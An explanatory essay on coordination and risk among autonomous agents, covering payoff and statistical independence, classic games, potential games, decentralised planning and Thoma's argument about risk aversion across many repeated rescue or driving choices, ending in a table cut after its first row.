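# When individual and collective interests align among autonomous agents, and when coordination problems arise

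## What do independence, conflict and coordination mean among agents?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs and assistants built on language models. Each acts for someone, such as a passenger, an investor or a hospital. When many agents act at once, each pursuing its own user's interests, their separate choices may not produce the best result for everyone. The outcome depends largely on whether the agents affect one another.

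Suppose a thousand automated rescue centres each handle the accidents in their own region with their own crews. One centre's choices don't affect anyone's chance of survival in another region, so a regulator can judge each centre's choices separately. A thousand self-driving cars on one road do affect each other. If one brakes late, the car behind has to brake harder, and if one cuts into a gap, another loses it. A regulator judging a car's choice therefore also has to consider its effects on other cars.

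The philosopher Johanna Thoma drew this contrast in a 2021 blog post for the London School of Economics, which criticized the habit of treating the ethics of self-driving cars as a question about one car in one emergency. MIT researchers asked people questions of this kind on the Moral Machine, a website that collected verdicts on crash dilemmas between 2016 and 2020. But whoever designs or regulates such cars decides how thousands of them will behave. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) calls these two framings "low-level" and "high-level". They can also be called the user's perspective, which treats a choice as the single case one person faces, and the designer's perspective, which treats it as a rule applied in many cases at once.

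Sometimes one agent's decision changes the outcomes open to others, or how likely those outcomes are. She grants that the two perspectives may not differ much in practice in these cases, because each user can see the benefit of a coordinated rule. Her own argument concerns the remaining cases, where agents hardly interact, such as a rescue centre choosing between two accidents or a car deciding whether to change lanes.

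### Agents, payoffs and risk

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the word "agent" only for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, and note that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe agents built on language models as systems that perceive, plan, call on software tools and act with limited human intervention. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. One principal may deploy many agents, as a delivery firm does with its vans, or each agent may have its own principal.

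A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is according to the agent's objective. The examples below assume that an agent serves its principal faithfully, so the same payoff applies to both. This assumption is generous to real systems, but it is useful because any remaining problems cannot come from disloyal or badly built agents.

Most choices have uncertain outcomes. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Thoma compares a certain £100 with a 50% chance of £300. A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected value alone, so it takes the gamble, which has an expected value of £150. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected value to reduce the chance of a bad outcome, and may well take the £100.

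Two bets can have the same expected value even when one risks far more than the other. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin flips. In one, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1. In the other, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either, though hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet.

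People are sometimes cautious about money because the first £100 may do more for them than the next £200. Economists call this decreasing marginal utility. It can make the safe £100 the better choice even for someone who maximises expected utility, which is the average of what the possible amounts of money are worth to them, weighted by probability. Thoma is interested in what she calls "pure" risk aversion, the caution that remains when every unit counts the same. Saving lives is the obvious example, since the third life saved matters as much as the first.

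A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An externality is an effect of one agent's choice on others that is not reflected in that agent's own payoff. An equilibrium can be very bad for everyone in it, often because of externalities.

### Three games

In the tables that follow, one agent picks a row and the other picks a column, at the same time and without binding agreements. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff first and the column agent's second.

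The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with a story about caps. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. For both of them, the best result is to end up with the two caps and the worst is to end up with neither. Each must decide separately whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose that software assistants decide for them, and that each person values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

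| | Rose's agent gives | Rose's agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill's agent gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill's agent keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose's agent gives, Bill's agent gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose's agent keeps, Bill's agent gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better either way, and the same reasoning holds for Rose's agent. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where each gets 1, although each would get 2 in the top left. This is a collective action problem, in which each agent's best choice for itself leads to a result that is worse for all.

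Giving always lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. An agent that counts only its own principal's payoff includes the loss but leaves out the gain to the other person, which is the externality.

An assistant perfectly devoted to Rose still keeps the cap, so the problem here doesn't come from a badly built agent. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning AI agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that agents that pass every test in isolation can still settle into bad equilibria together. The problem can also arise when the principals are unselfish because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the reasoning works for any goals the players rationally pursue. Two charities could face the same payoff table if each counted only meals for its own clients.

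The second game is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both go after it. Either can instead catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **One hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **One hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria if neither hunter randomises. When both hunt stag, a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. When both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. The best joint outcome, both hunting stag, is now stable. This is a coordination problem, meaning that there are several stable joint choices and agents do well only if their choices fit together.

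The hunters may fail to coordinate on the stag because neither is confident enough that the other will hunt it. If one hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability $p$, hunting stag has an expected value of $4p$, while the hare brings 3 for certain. A risk-neutral hunter therefore needs $p$ to be above three quarters. One who treats the other's choice as a coin flip expects only 2 from the stag and takes the hare. The threshold depends on the payoffs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has a stag hunt in which the stag is worth 2 and the hare 1, so a probability just above one half is enough.

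Coordination is harder in larger groups. Suppose the managers of eleven factories all want a clean lake, but it stays clean only if every factory holds back from polluting. If each manager thinks each of the others has an independent 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten others do so is 1 in 1,024, which is too low for a manager to rely on.

A change that solves a stag hunt may not help in a prisoner's dilemma. One such change is having the players move in turn, so that the second sees what the first has done. In a stag hunt, if the first hunter goes after the stag, the second does best to join in. The first foresees this and goes after the stag. In the cap game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, the second player keeps their cap whatever the first has done, and the first, foreseeing this, keeps theirs too.

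The stag hunt involves a slight conflict of interest, although it is usually described as having none. Parties have a conflict of interest when they rank the possible joint outcomes differently. The hunters agree that both hunting stag is best. They disagree only about the outcomes in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, because each would rather be the one hunting hare. There is no conflict between two drivers who care only about avoiding a crash, and who each get 1 if both keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. The drivers rank the four outcomes the same way, with both keeping left as good as both keeping right. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, because every joint outcome gives all agents the same payoff.

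Symmetric goals are different from shared goals, though the two are easy to confuse. Hammond and colleagues contrast two agents that both want a prize only one can win with two agents on a team that wins or loses together. All four agents could contain the same line of code, "win the prize", but only the teammates have a common payoff.

The third game, chicken, is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. In a more ordinary version, two cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge.

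| | Other car yields | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **One car yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **One car goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A car does best by going if the other yields, and by yielding if the other goes. So there are two equilibria without randomising, and in each, one car goes and the other yields. Both cars prefer either equilibrium to a crash, but each prefers the one where it goes first, so they face both a coordination problem and a conflict of interest. In a third equilibrium, each car yields with probability one half. Both then drive onto the bridge one time in four, and the average payoff is only 2.

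With these numbers, the highest total is 6, when both cars yield, but this outcome is not stable because either car could gain by going instead. If yielding together wastes time and is worth only 2 to each car, the game is still chicken, but the highest total is now 5, when one car goes and the other yields, which is an equilibrium. The order of the payoffs determines which outcomes are stable, while the outcome with the highest total can also depend on their sizes.

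The size of the payoffs also determines how much a conflict matters. Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on one road as having nearly identical goals, because a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either. That seems fair as a matter of scale. If the crash is set at minus 1,000 in the table, the conflict over who goes first is trivial by comparison, but it still exists, and the cars have to resolve it before they reach the bridge.

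Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" differently, to describe an outcome. When agents have partly different goals, an outcome counts as conflict if another outcome would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Two agents can have a conflict of interest, as the cars on the bridge do, and still avoid conflict in this sense.

### Two kinds of independence

In all three games, one agent's choice can change what the other gets. Payoff independence is the absence of any such effect: no agent's choice changes the outcomes, or the probabilities of outcomes, that others face. If agent $i$ makes choice $a_i$ and gets outcome $x_i$, the condition is

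$$P(x_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n) = P(x_i \mid a_i)$$

for every agent. Knowing what all the others chose adds nothing to a forecast of how agent $i$ will fare, once its own choice is known.

Payoff independence has to hold for every option. In the stag hunt, a hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, but the payoff from hunting stag depends on the other hunter's choice, so the game as a whole does not have payoff independence.

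Statistical independence is a different property. It means that learning how one case turned out says nothing about how another will. For fixed choices, the probability of a whole set of outcomes is then the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

People often say "independent" for both, and either can hold without the other.

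Two farms in the same valley can have independent payoffs even though their outcomes are correlated. Suppose they draw on separate wells, sell at fixed prices and cannot affect each other's harvest. A drought comes one year in five and ruins any wheat in the valley. If both farms plant wheat, each loses its crop with probability one fifth, whatever its neighbour does. Because they lose it in the same years, the chance that both fail is also one fifth, whereas it would be one in twenty-five if the failures were unrelated. The shared weather gives neither farmer a reason to consult the other about planting, but it matters to an insurer that covers both, which would face two claims in the same year.

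Now suppose two drivers meet at a junction, each in a car with its own unrelated mechanical faults. If the first pushes in, the second has to brake hard, and that car's worn brakes are ten times more likely to fail in a hard stop than in a gentle one. The first driver's choice changes the second driver's odds, so the drivers no longer have payoff independence. The faults are still statistically independent, so learning that a tyre burst on the first car doesn't change the probability that the second car's brakes will fail. (A collision is different, since it happens to both cars at once.) The drivers have a reason to settle who goes first, even though their cars' faults are unrelated.

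Thoma distinguishes payoff independence from probabilistic independence. Having set aside the cases in which agents affect one another, she separately assumes that the repeated rescue choices in her example are "probabilistically independent". She needs this second assumption because agents that don't affect one another can still fail together. If all thousand rescue centres ran on one dispatch program, they would still have payoff independence, since no centre's decision would affect another region's victims, but a fault in the program could stop them all on the same night. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many agents fail together because they share software, data or infrastructure.

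Choices can be correlated in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a prisoner's dilemma between replicas, two players so alike that they will always make the same move. Neither player's move causes the other's, but each is excellent evidence of what the other will do. Some philosophers conclude that a replica should cooperate, since only the matching outcomes can occur. Others reply that defecting still gives a player a better outcome whatever the other does, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

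## Why does separate choice serve everyone when no agent affects another?

If a rescue centre's choices have no effect outside its own region, the centre can find its best option using only facts about that region. When every centre does this, the expected number of lives saved across all regions is as high as any central planner could make it. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that often fail.

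### The proof

Suppose there are $n$ agents, and agent $i$ makes choice $a_i$. Under payoff independence, its payoff $u_i$ depends only on $a_i$ and chance, so the other agents' choices don't affect its expected payoff $v_i(a_i)$.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected total for any joint choice is

$$E[u_1 + \cdots + u_n] = v_1(a_1) + \cdots + v_n(a_n).$$

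Each term on the right depends on one agent's choice and no other. Let $a_i^*$ be the choice that makes $v_i$ as large as possible. No term can exceed $v_i(a_i^*)$, so for every joint choice

$$v_1(a_1) + \cdots + v_n(a_n) \le v_1(a_1^*) + \cdots + v_n(a_n^*).$$

The right-hand side is the total the agents get when each chooses the option best for itself. If one of them picks a worse option, the total falls by exactly what that agent loses.

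Suppose three rescue centres each have the crew to attend one of two accidents.

| Centre | Safe option | Risky option | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Save 2 for certain | 1 in 2 chance of saving 6 (expected 3) | Risky |
| Valley | Save 4 for certain | 1 in 4 chance of saving 8 (expected 2) | Safe |
| Mountain | Save 1 for certain | 1 in 2 chance of saving 6 (expected 3) | Risky |

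When the centres choose separately, they save 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 people on average. Each of the seven other joint choices would save between 5 and 9.

Harbour's better option is the same whatever Valley and Mountain do, so Harbour doesn't have to predict their choices or talk to them. In the stag hunt, a hunter's better option depends on what the others do. Separate choice also saves much computation. If a thousand centres had two options each, a planner comparing every joint choice would face $2^{1000}$ combinations, a number with 302 digits, while each centre choosing for itself would compare only two options.

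Each region also gets the best result that any joint choice could give it, so a planner who counted every Harbour life twice would still want the same three choices. Neither Harbour nor Mountain has to give up its better option. The regions still have a conflict of interest in the strict sense, because Harbour and Mountain would disagree about which of them should give up its better option if one had to.

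### Correlated outcomes

The proof does not require the outcomes to be statistically independent. Suppose Harbour's and Mountain's risky rescues both need a helicopter, and each centre's helicopter can fly on half of all days. The table shows how many people the three centres save in total under different weather patterns, including the 4 people Valley is certain to save.

| Weather in the two regions | People saved in total | Average |
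|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4, 10 or 16, with chances 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 10 |
| Always the same | 4 or 16, with chances 1/2 and 1/2 | 10 |
| Always opposite | 10 every time | 10 |

The spread changes a lot, but the average stays at 10. Expected values add up whether or not the outcomes are related.

Sharing information can still help when agents' circumstances are correlated. Suppose the weather is always the same in both regions and Mountain's lookout can see a storm coming in time to warn Harbour. Harbour can then save 2 people on stormy days and 6 on clear ones, an average of 4 instead of 3, even though neither centre's choice affects the other. Agents who choose separately can do without communication only if each already has all the available information relevant to its own case.

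### What breaks the result

The proof also assumes that the collective aim is a sum. Suppose a regulator wants to avoid any year with more than ten road deaths across two districts. Each district has an automated traffic system with two settings. The steady setting leads to 5 deaths every year. The variable setting leads to either 0 or 8 with equal probability, an average of 4. Outcomes in the two districts are independent.

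| Settings | Expected deaths | Chance of more than ten deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Both steady | 10 | 0 |
| One steady, one variable | 9 | 1/2 |
| Both variable | 8 | 1/4 |

If each system minimises expected deaths in its own district, both pick the variable setting. That gives the lowest expected total, but also a one in four chance of the kind of year the regulator wants to avoid. If both systems are instead programmed with the regulator's aim, each should match the other's setting, whether steady or variable, so they face a coordination problem even though neither affects deaths in the other's district.

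When the aim is to keep total deaths from exceeding a threshold, it also matters whether the districts' bad years coincide. If they always do, two districts with variable settings together exceed ten deaths half the time. If one district's bad year is always the other's good year, the total is 8 every year, which is below the threshold.

The result also fails when agents share a budget, because one agent's choice can remove an option from another. Suppose two districts share one ambulance and each has a patient on the same night. East's patient has a 0.7 chance of surviving with the ambulance and 0.5 without it. West's patient has a 0.8 chance with it and 0.2 without. Each district does better with the ambulance, so both call for it. On average, 1.3 patients survive if it goes to West and 0.9 if it goes to East. If it goes to whichever district calls first, and each is equally likely to be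 first, the average is 1.1.

A price can sometimes restore separate choice. If a district is charged the equivalent of 0.4 lives for using the ambulance, East declines it because it would gain only 0.2, and West takes it because it would gain 0.6. Mathematicians call the general method Lagrange relaxation. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) describes its successes in areas such as resource allocation and online matching, but also cites a proof that its errors can be arbitrarily large. A price can fail, for example, when both patients would gain 0.6, because both districts ask for the ambulance at any lower price and neither does at any higher price.

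Ride-hailing companies face a similar constraint, because only one driver can fulfil each order. DiDi and Lyft nevertheless estimate the value of the whole fleet's position by adding up separate estimates for each driver. Chen and Peng partly explain why such sums can work well. They study rules that score each agent on its own situation and serve the highest-scoring agents first. For $N$ agents, the error from adding separate values grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$. The bound on the error per agent therefore shrinks as the fleet grows, and is ten times smaller for 10,000 drivers than for 100. This result applies to estimating the value of a given rule, not to finding the best one.

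Separate choice can also go wrong when an agent's principal does not bear the harm the agent causes. Thoma points out that many artificial agents make decisions that risk severe harm to humans, who need not be the agent's principal. Suppose a thousand delivery robots work in a thousand different towns. Driving fast earns each robot's owner an extra £3 a day but imposes an expected cost of £10 a day on pedestrians. No robot affects another, so the robots maximise the owners' total by driving fast, which raises it by £3,000 a day at an expected cost to pedestrians of £10,000. The proof is still valid, but the total in it excludes the cost to pedestrians. If each owner had to pay the £10, driving fast would lose the owner £7 a day and the robots would slow down.

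### Potential games

Payoff independence is a strong requirement, and agents that affect one another can sometimes manage with separate choice too. In the LSE blog post *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma notes that anyone judging a car's behaviour from one person's perspective has to hold fixed how all the other cars behave. If each agent does this and changes its choice whenever it could do better, the agents in some games could keep switching forever.

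Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of games in 1996 in which this can't happen, provided that the agents switch one at a time and have finitely many options. In a potential game there is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint choice, called the potential, that tracks every agent's incentives. Write $a_{-i}$ for the choices of everyone except agent $i$. If agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others stay put, then

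$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

When one agent switches, its gain equals the rise in the potential $\Phi$. Every self-interested switch therefore raises $\Phi$, so the agents can never return to an earlier joint choice. Eventually no agent can gain by switching alone, and the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. Payoff independence is a simple case, with $\Phi = v_1(a_1) + \cdots + v_n(a_n)$. In a common-payoff game, the shared payoff is itself a potential.

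Suppose two delivery vans each choose between a main road and a side road. The main road takes 10 minutes if one van uses it and 14 minutes each if both do. The side road takes 12 minutes for one van and 20 minutes each for both. Less time is better, so here each van's switches lower the potential.

| Routes | Minutes for each van | Total minutes | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the main road | 14 and 14 | 28 | 10 + 14 = 24 |
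| One on each road | 10 and 12 | 22 | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| Both on the side road | 20 and 20 | 40 | 12 + 20 = 32 |

The potential adds up the times as if the vans had joined each road one after the other. If both are on the main road and one moves to the side road, that van saves 2 minutes and the potential falls by 2. If both are on the side road and one leaves, that van saves 10 minutes and the potential falls by 10. Either way they end up on different roads, which also gives the lowest total. The vans have to switch one at a time, because if both leave the main road at once, they meet on the side road, and if both then turn back, they meet on the main road again.

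But the equilibrium they reach may not be the best outcome. Suppose roadworks raise the time for a van alone on the side road to 15 minutes. Each van takes 14 minutes when both share the main road, so neither will move, and the total stays at 28. With one van on each road, it would be 25. Each van on the main road slows the other by 4 minutes, which is an externality. The price of anarchy measures such losses as the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 28/25, or 1.12.

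The cap game from the previous section is also a potential game. Its potential is the number of agents that keep their caps, because keeping always adds 1 to the keeper's payoff. The potential is highest when both keep, the joint choice with the lowest total payoff. The stag hunt has a potential of 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise, so both equilibria are peaks and the hare equilibrium is the higher one.

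*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a test that helps explain these bad equilibria. The test splits a game into component games, each with its own set of "active" players whose choices influence the payoffs. The original game has a potential exactly when all the active players in each component have identical payoff functions. The test puts no condition on the other players' payoffs. In the cap game, one component contains only the effects of Bill's agent's choice. Only Bill's agent is active there, so Rose's gain from a gift does not affect the potential.

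Agents that learn by trial and error can also reach these equilibria. *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (2026) cites proofs that multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn from rewards at the same time, converges to Nash equilibria in games that have a potential function for each state of the world.

### Agents that act over time

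So far each agent has chosen once, but a real agent's choices also affect its later options. Computer scientists model this with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions.

In a decentralised Markov decision process, several agents work for one joint reward, and each may see only part of the state, though their combined observations would reveal all of it. Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard in general, even for two agents.

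Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, identified conditions that make it easier. They divide the state into a part for each agent and an external part, such as the weather or the time of day, which can affect the agents but which they can't change. An agent's local state is its own part together with the external part. The problem can then be independent in three respects:

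- Transitions are independent if an agent's next state depends only on its own local state, its own action and the external part.
- Observations are independent if what an agent sees depends only on its own local states and action.
- Rewards are independent if each agent has a local reward that depends only on its own local states and action, and the joint reward rises whenever a local reward does.

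If all three conditions hold and each agent can see its own local state, the problem splits into a separate single-agent problem for each agent. This extends the earlier proof to choices made in sequence. Outcomes can still be correlated because the shared external part can affect every agent at once, as when a storm hits them all.

Chen and Peng show how much correlation a split can tolerate. For two agents $A$ and $B$ following a given policy, they ask when the value of their joint position is exactly the sum of one value for each. This works for every choice of local rewards if and only if the joint transition probabilities have the form

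$$P_{AB} = \sum_j x_j \, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)},$$

where the weights $x_j$ add up to 1 and each product describes two agents moving independently. If a storm strikes both agents on half of all days, at random, one product can describe stormy days and another clear days, each with weight one half. The agents' fortunes are then correlated, but their values still add.

The reward condition needs care when outcomes are uncertain, because it allows joint rewards that are not sums. Suppose the joint reward is the square root of two agents' total reward, and one agent can take 4 for certain or an even chance of 10 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected local reward, 5 compared with 4. But if the other agent has earned nothing, the expected joint reward is 2 from the certain option and about 1.6 from the gamble. If the other agent has earned 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.24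 compared with 10.20. The first agent's best choice therefore depends on what the other has earned, which could not happen if the joint reward were a sum.

### When only the rewards are joint

Becker and colleagues mainly studied agents with independent transitions and observations but a partly joint reward. Their example is a team of Mars rovers that explore neighbouring areas and can't communicate during the day. Two rovers can both collect data at some sites on the border between their areas. One site is worth 9, and a second visit adds nothing. Another is worth 5 if one rover visits and 15 if both do, because the two sets of data complement each other.

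Suppose two rovers each have time for one more site, and each has a private site worth 6. If each counts only its own reward, both go to the site worth 9, and the team gets 9 when it could have had 15 by sending one of them to its private site. With the complementary site, each rover compares 5 with 6 and goes to its private site, so the team gets 12 when it could have had 15 by sending both to the complementary site.

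To avoid such mistakes, a rover only needs to know the probability $p$ that its partner will visit the shared site, not its partner's whole plan. Visiting the shared site, which is worth 9, adds $9 - 9p$ to the team's expected total, so the rover should go to its private site if $p$ is above one third.

The rovers could plan by taking turns, each finding its best policy given the other's, but they might get stuck on a suboptimal pair of policies. If both plan to visit their private sites, sending only one of them to the complementary site lowers the team's total from 12 to 11, so neither changes its plan. Becker and colleagues avoid this with their coverage set algorithm, which first finds every policy that would be best for one rover at some value of $p$, or some combination of values if there are several shared sites. It then pairs each of these policies with the other rover's best response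 and keeps the best pair, which they prove is always optimal.

The algorithm was tested on 200 random problems with two rovers and five sites each, and each problem was tried with two, three and four shared sites. The tests skipped any case in which the first stage found more than 600 policies. The algorithm solved all the problems with two shared sites, 79% of those with three and 76% of those with four. With four shared sites, the solved problems took between 1.5 seconds and about four hours on a 2004-era desktop processor. The algorithm found good answers much sooner. Its first answer was worth more than 90% of the optimum in nearly every problem, and it spent most of the computing time proving that no better answer existed.

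These problems were small, with only 50 states for each rover. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) describes a later method that is several orders of magnitude more efficient. Becker and colleagues also suggest applying their framework to agents that share a resource and incur a penalty if their combined use exceeds the supply. The two districts would fit if they could hire a second ambulance at a cost.

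In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein compare how hard these problems become as the forms of independence are removed. The table sorts the problems into standard worst-case complexity classes. Algorithms can solve P-complete problems in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Nobody knows an algorithm that fast for NP-complete problems, and none can exist for NEXP-complete problems.

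| What is independent | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |
| Transitions and observations only | NP-complete |
| Rewards only | NEXP-complete |

Giving each agent its own reward doesn't make the worst case any easier if the agents can still change one another's situations. Allen and Zilberstein found that the planning problem stays NEXP-complete even when agents interact only through specific events, such as one agent finishing a task that another needs before it can start. Even an agent that cares only about its own reward still has to plan around what the others might do.

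## Does a risk worth avoiding once remain worth avoiding in thousands of independent cases?

The proof in the previous section compares options by their averages. Many people, however, will accept a lower average to be sure of saving someone. Thoma argues that this caution can be reasonable for a person facing one case and unreasonable for a designer deciding thousands of them, even when no case affects any other.

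### Two cases, once and many times

An automated rescue centre must send its only team to one of two fatal accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Choosing the second would save more people on average, 1.5 against 1. Thoma thinks that many people, on reflection, would still send the team to the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving the three people to 34%. The expected number saved at the second accident is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre would still choose it.

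Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such choices in advance, with the same rule for all of them and independent outcomes. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people. Always taking the risky one (at 50%) saves 150 on average, and does worse than the safe rule only if 33 or fewer of the 100 attempts succeed. If $X$ is the number of successes, the binomial distribution gives

$$P(X \le 33) = \sum_{k=0}^{33} \binom{100}{k} \frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 0.0004.$$

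That is about 0.04%, comfortably within the "<0.5%" that Thoma gives.

The 34% version is much less clear-cut. Over 100 cases the risky rule saves 102 people on average, but it has a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100. That chance falls to 1% only after about 27,000 cases. How many repetitions a designer needs depends heavily on how close the two options are.

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside, while another car with two people in it comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lane, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lane leads to fewer expected deaths (0.002 rather than 0.003), but Thoma expects many people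 to stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

| Rule | Once | Expected deaths in 100,000 cases | Chance of an unusual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance of one death | 300 | 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 |
| Change lane | 0.1% chance of two deaths | 200 | 0.68% chance of more than 250 |

Thoma gives the last two figures as "<0.1%" and about 0.7%. The first is slightly too low, but the error doesn't affect her argument. A more direct comparison is the probability that changing lane would kill more people in total than staying, which is about 0.01% if the two totals are independent.

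### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson raised the same puzzle about money in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered some lunch companions a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague turned it down but said he would accept 100 such tosses.

The numbers match those in the rescue case, where going to the second accident instead of saving one person for certain saves either two more lives or one fewer. The chance of losing money overall on 100 tosses is therefore also 0.04%.

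Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. He proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, that person should refuse the series too. Whatever the first 99 tosses bring, one more would lower the person's expected utility, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

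The condition that someone refuse the single bet at every level of wealth is demanding. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth accepts the bet once they have more than $200. Someone with an exponential utility function who is just cautious enough to meet the condition would also refuse any coin toss with a possible loss of $150, however large the prize. Samuelson's colleague could have been consistent if he was willing to take a single toss when somewhat richer.

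Samuelson also disputed the common belief that an insurance company becomes safer simply by taking on more risks. One toss has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $150. The total of 100 tosses has a standard deviation of $1,500, and the worst possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. The standard deviation of the average falls to $15 a toss, but the colleague would win or lose the total.

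Sharing a bet, by contrast, reduces each person's risk. If 100 people divide one toss equally, each wins $2 or loses $1, with a standard deviation of only $1.50. An insurer with many shareholders both adds risks together and divides them, and the dividing is what makes each shareholder's position safer.

### Why deaths can't be spread like money

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that when a government spreads a project's gains and losses over enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk approaches zero. The government can then judge the project by its expected value, even though every taxpayer is risk averse.

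For small risks, the amount a person would pay to avoid a gamble is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}a\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $a$ measures the person's aversion to risk. If $n$ people share the gamble equally, each bears $\sigma/n$, so their combined cost is

$$n \times \tfrac{1}{2}a\left(\frac{\sigma}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{a\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

Suppose a project's return has a standard deviation of £10 million and $a$ is 0.0001 per pound. The risk costs taxpayers £5,000 in total if it is spread over a million of them, and £500 if it is spread over ten million. This result holds only if the project's return is unrelated to taxpayers' other income, because a loss hurts more in a year when they are already poorer.

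Unlike a loss of £1 million, which a million people can share at £1 each, a death can't be divided. Even when a road rule spreads a small risk of dying across everyone who might be at the roadside, each resulting death falls entirely on one person. An authority can spread the cost of compensating the family, but not the death's other harms.

So Arrow and Lind's result can't justify a risk-neutral rescue centre. The designer has to argue from the combined outcome of many separate rescues. Going from one risky rescue to 100 also raises the standard deviation of the total, from 1.5 lives to 15, but the average advantage over the safe rule grows faster, from half a life to 50 lives.

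### A formula for caution

Decreasing marginal utility can't explain caution in the rescue case, where every life counts the same. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative to expected-utility theory that allows two people to agree on the value and probability of every outcome and still choose differently.

List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, with values $u_1 \le u_2 \le \cdots \le u_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

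$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} r(p_k + \cdots + p_n)\,(u_k - u_{k-1}).$$

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of getting at least that much. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, so the agent is risk averse.

With $r(p) = p^2$, a single trip to the second accident scores

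$$0 + (0.5)^2 \times 3 = 0.75.$$

The safe option scores 1, so the agent takes it. For 100 independent trips, the possible totals go up in threes, and the score is

$$3\sum_{k=1}^{100} P(X \ge k)^2.$$

The chance that two independent rounds of 100 trips both have at least $k$ successes is $P(X \ge k)^2$. Adding these chances over every $k$ gives the average number of successes in the worse of the two rounds. Each round averages 50 successes, and two rounds differ by 5.63 on average, so the worse one averages about 50 − 2.82 = 47.18. The score is 3 × 47.18, or about 141.5. The safe rule scores 100, so the same agent now prefers the risky rule.

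| Number of cases | Safe rule | Risky rule, expected lives | Risky rule, risk-weighted score | Chance the risky rule saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
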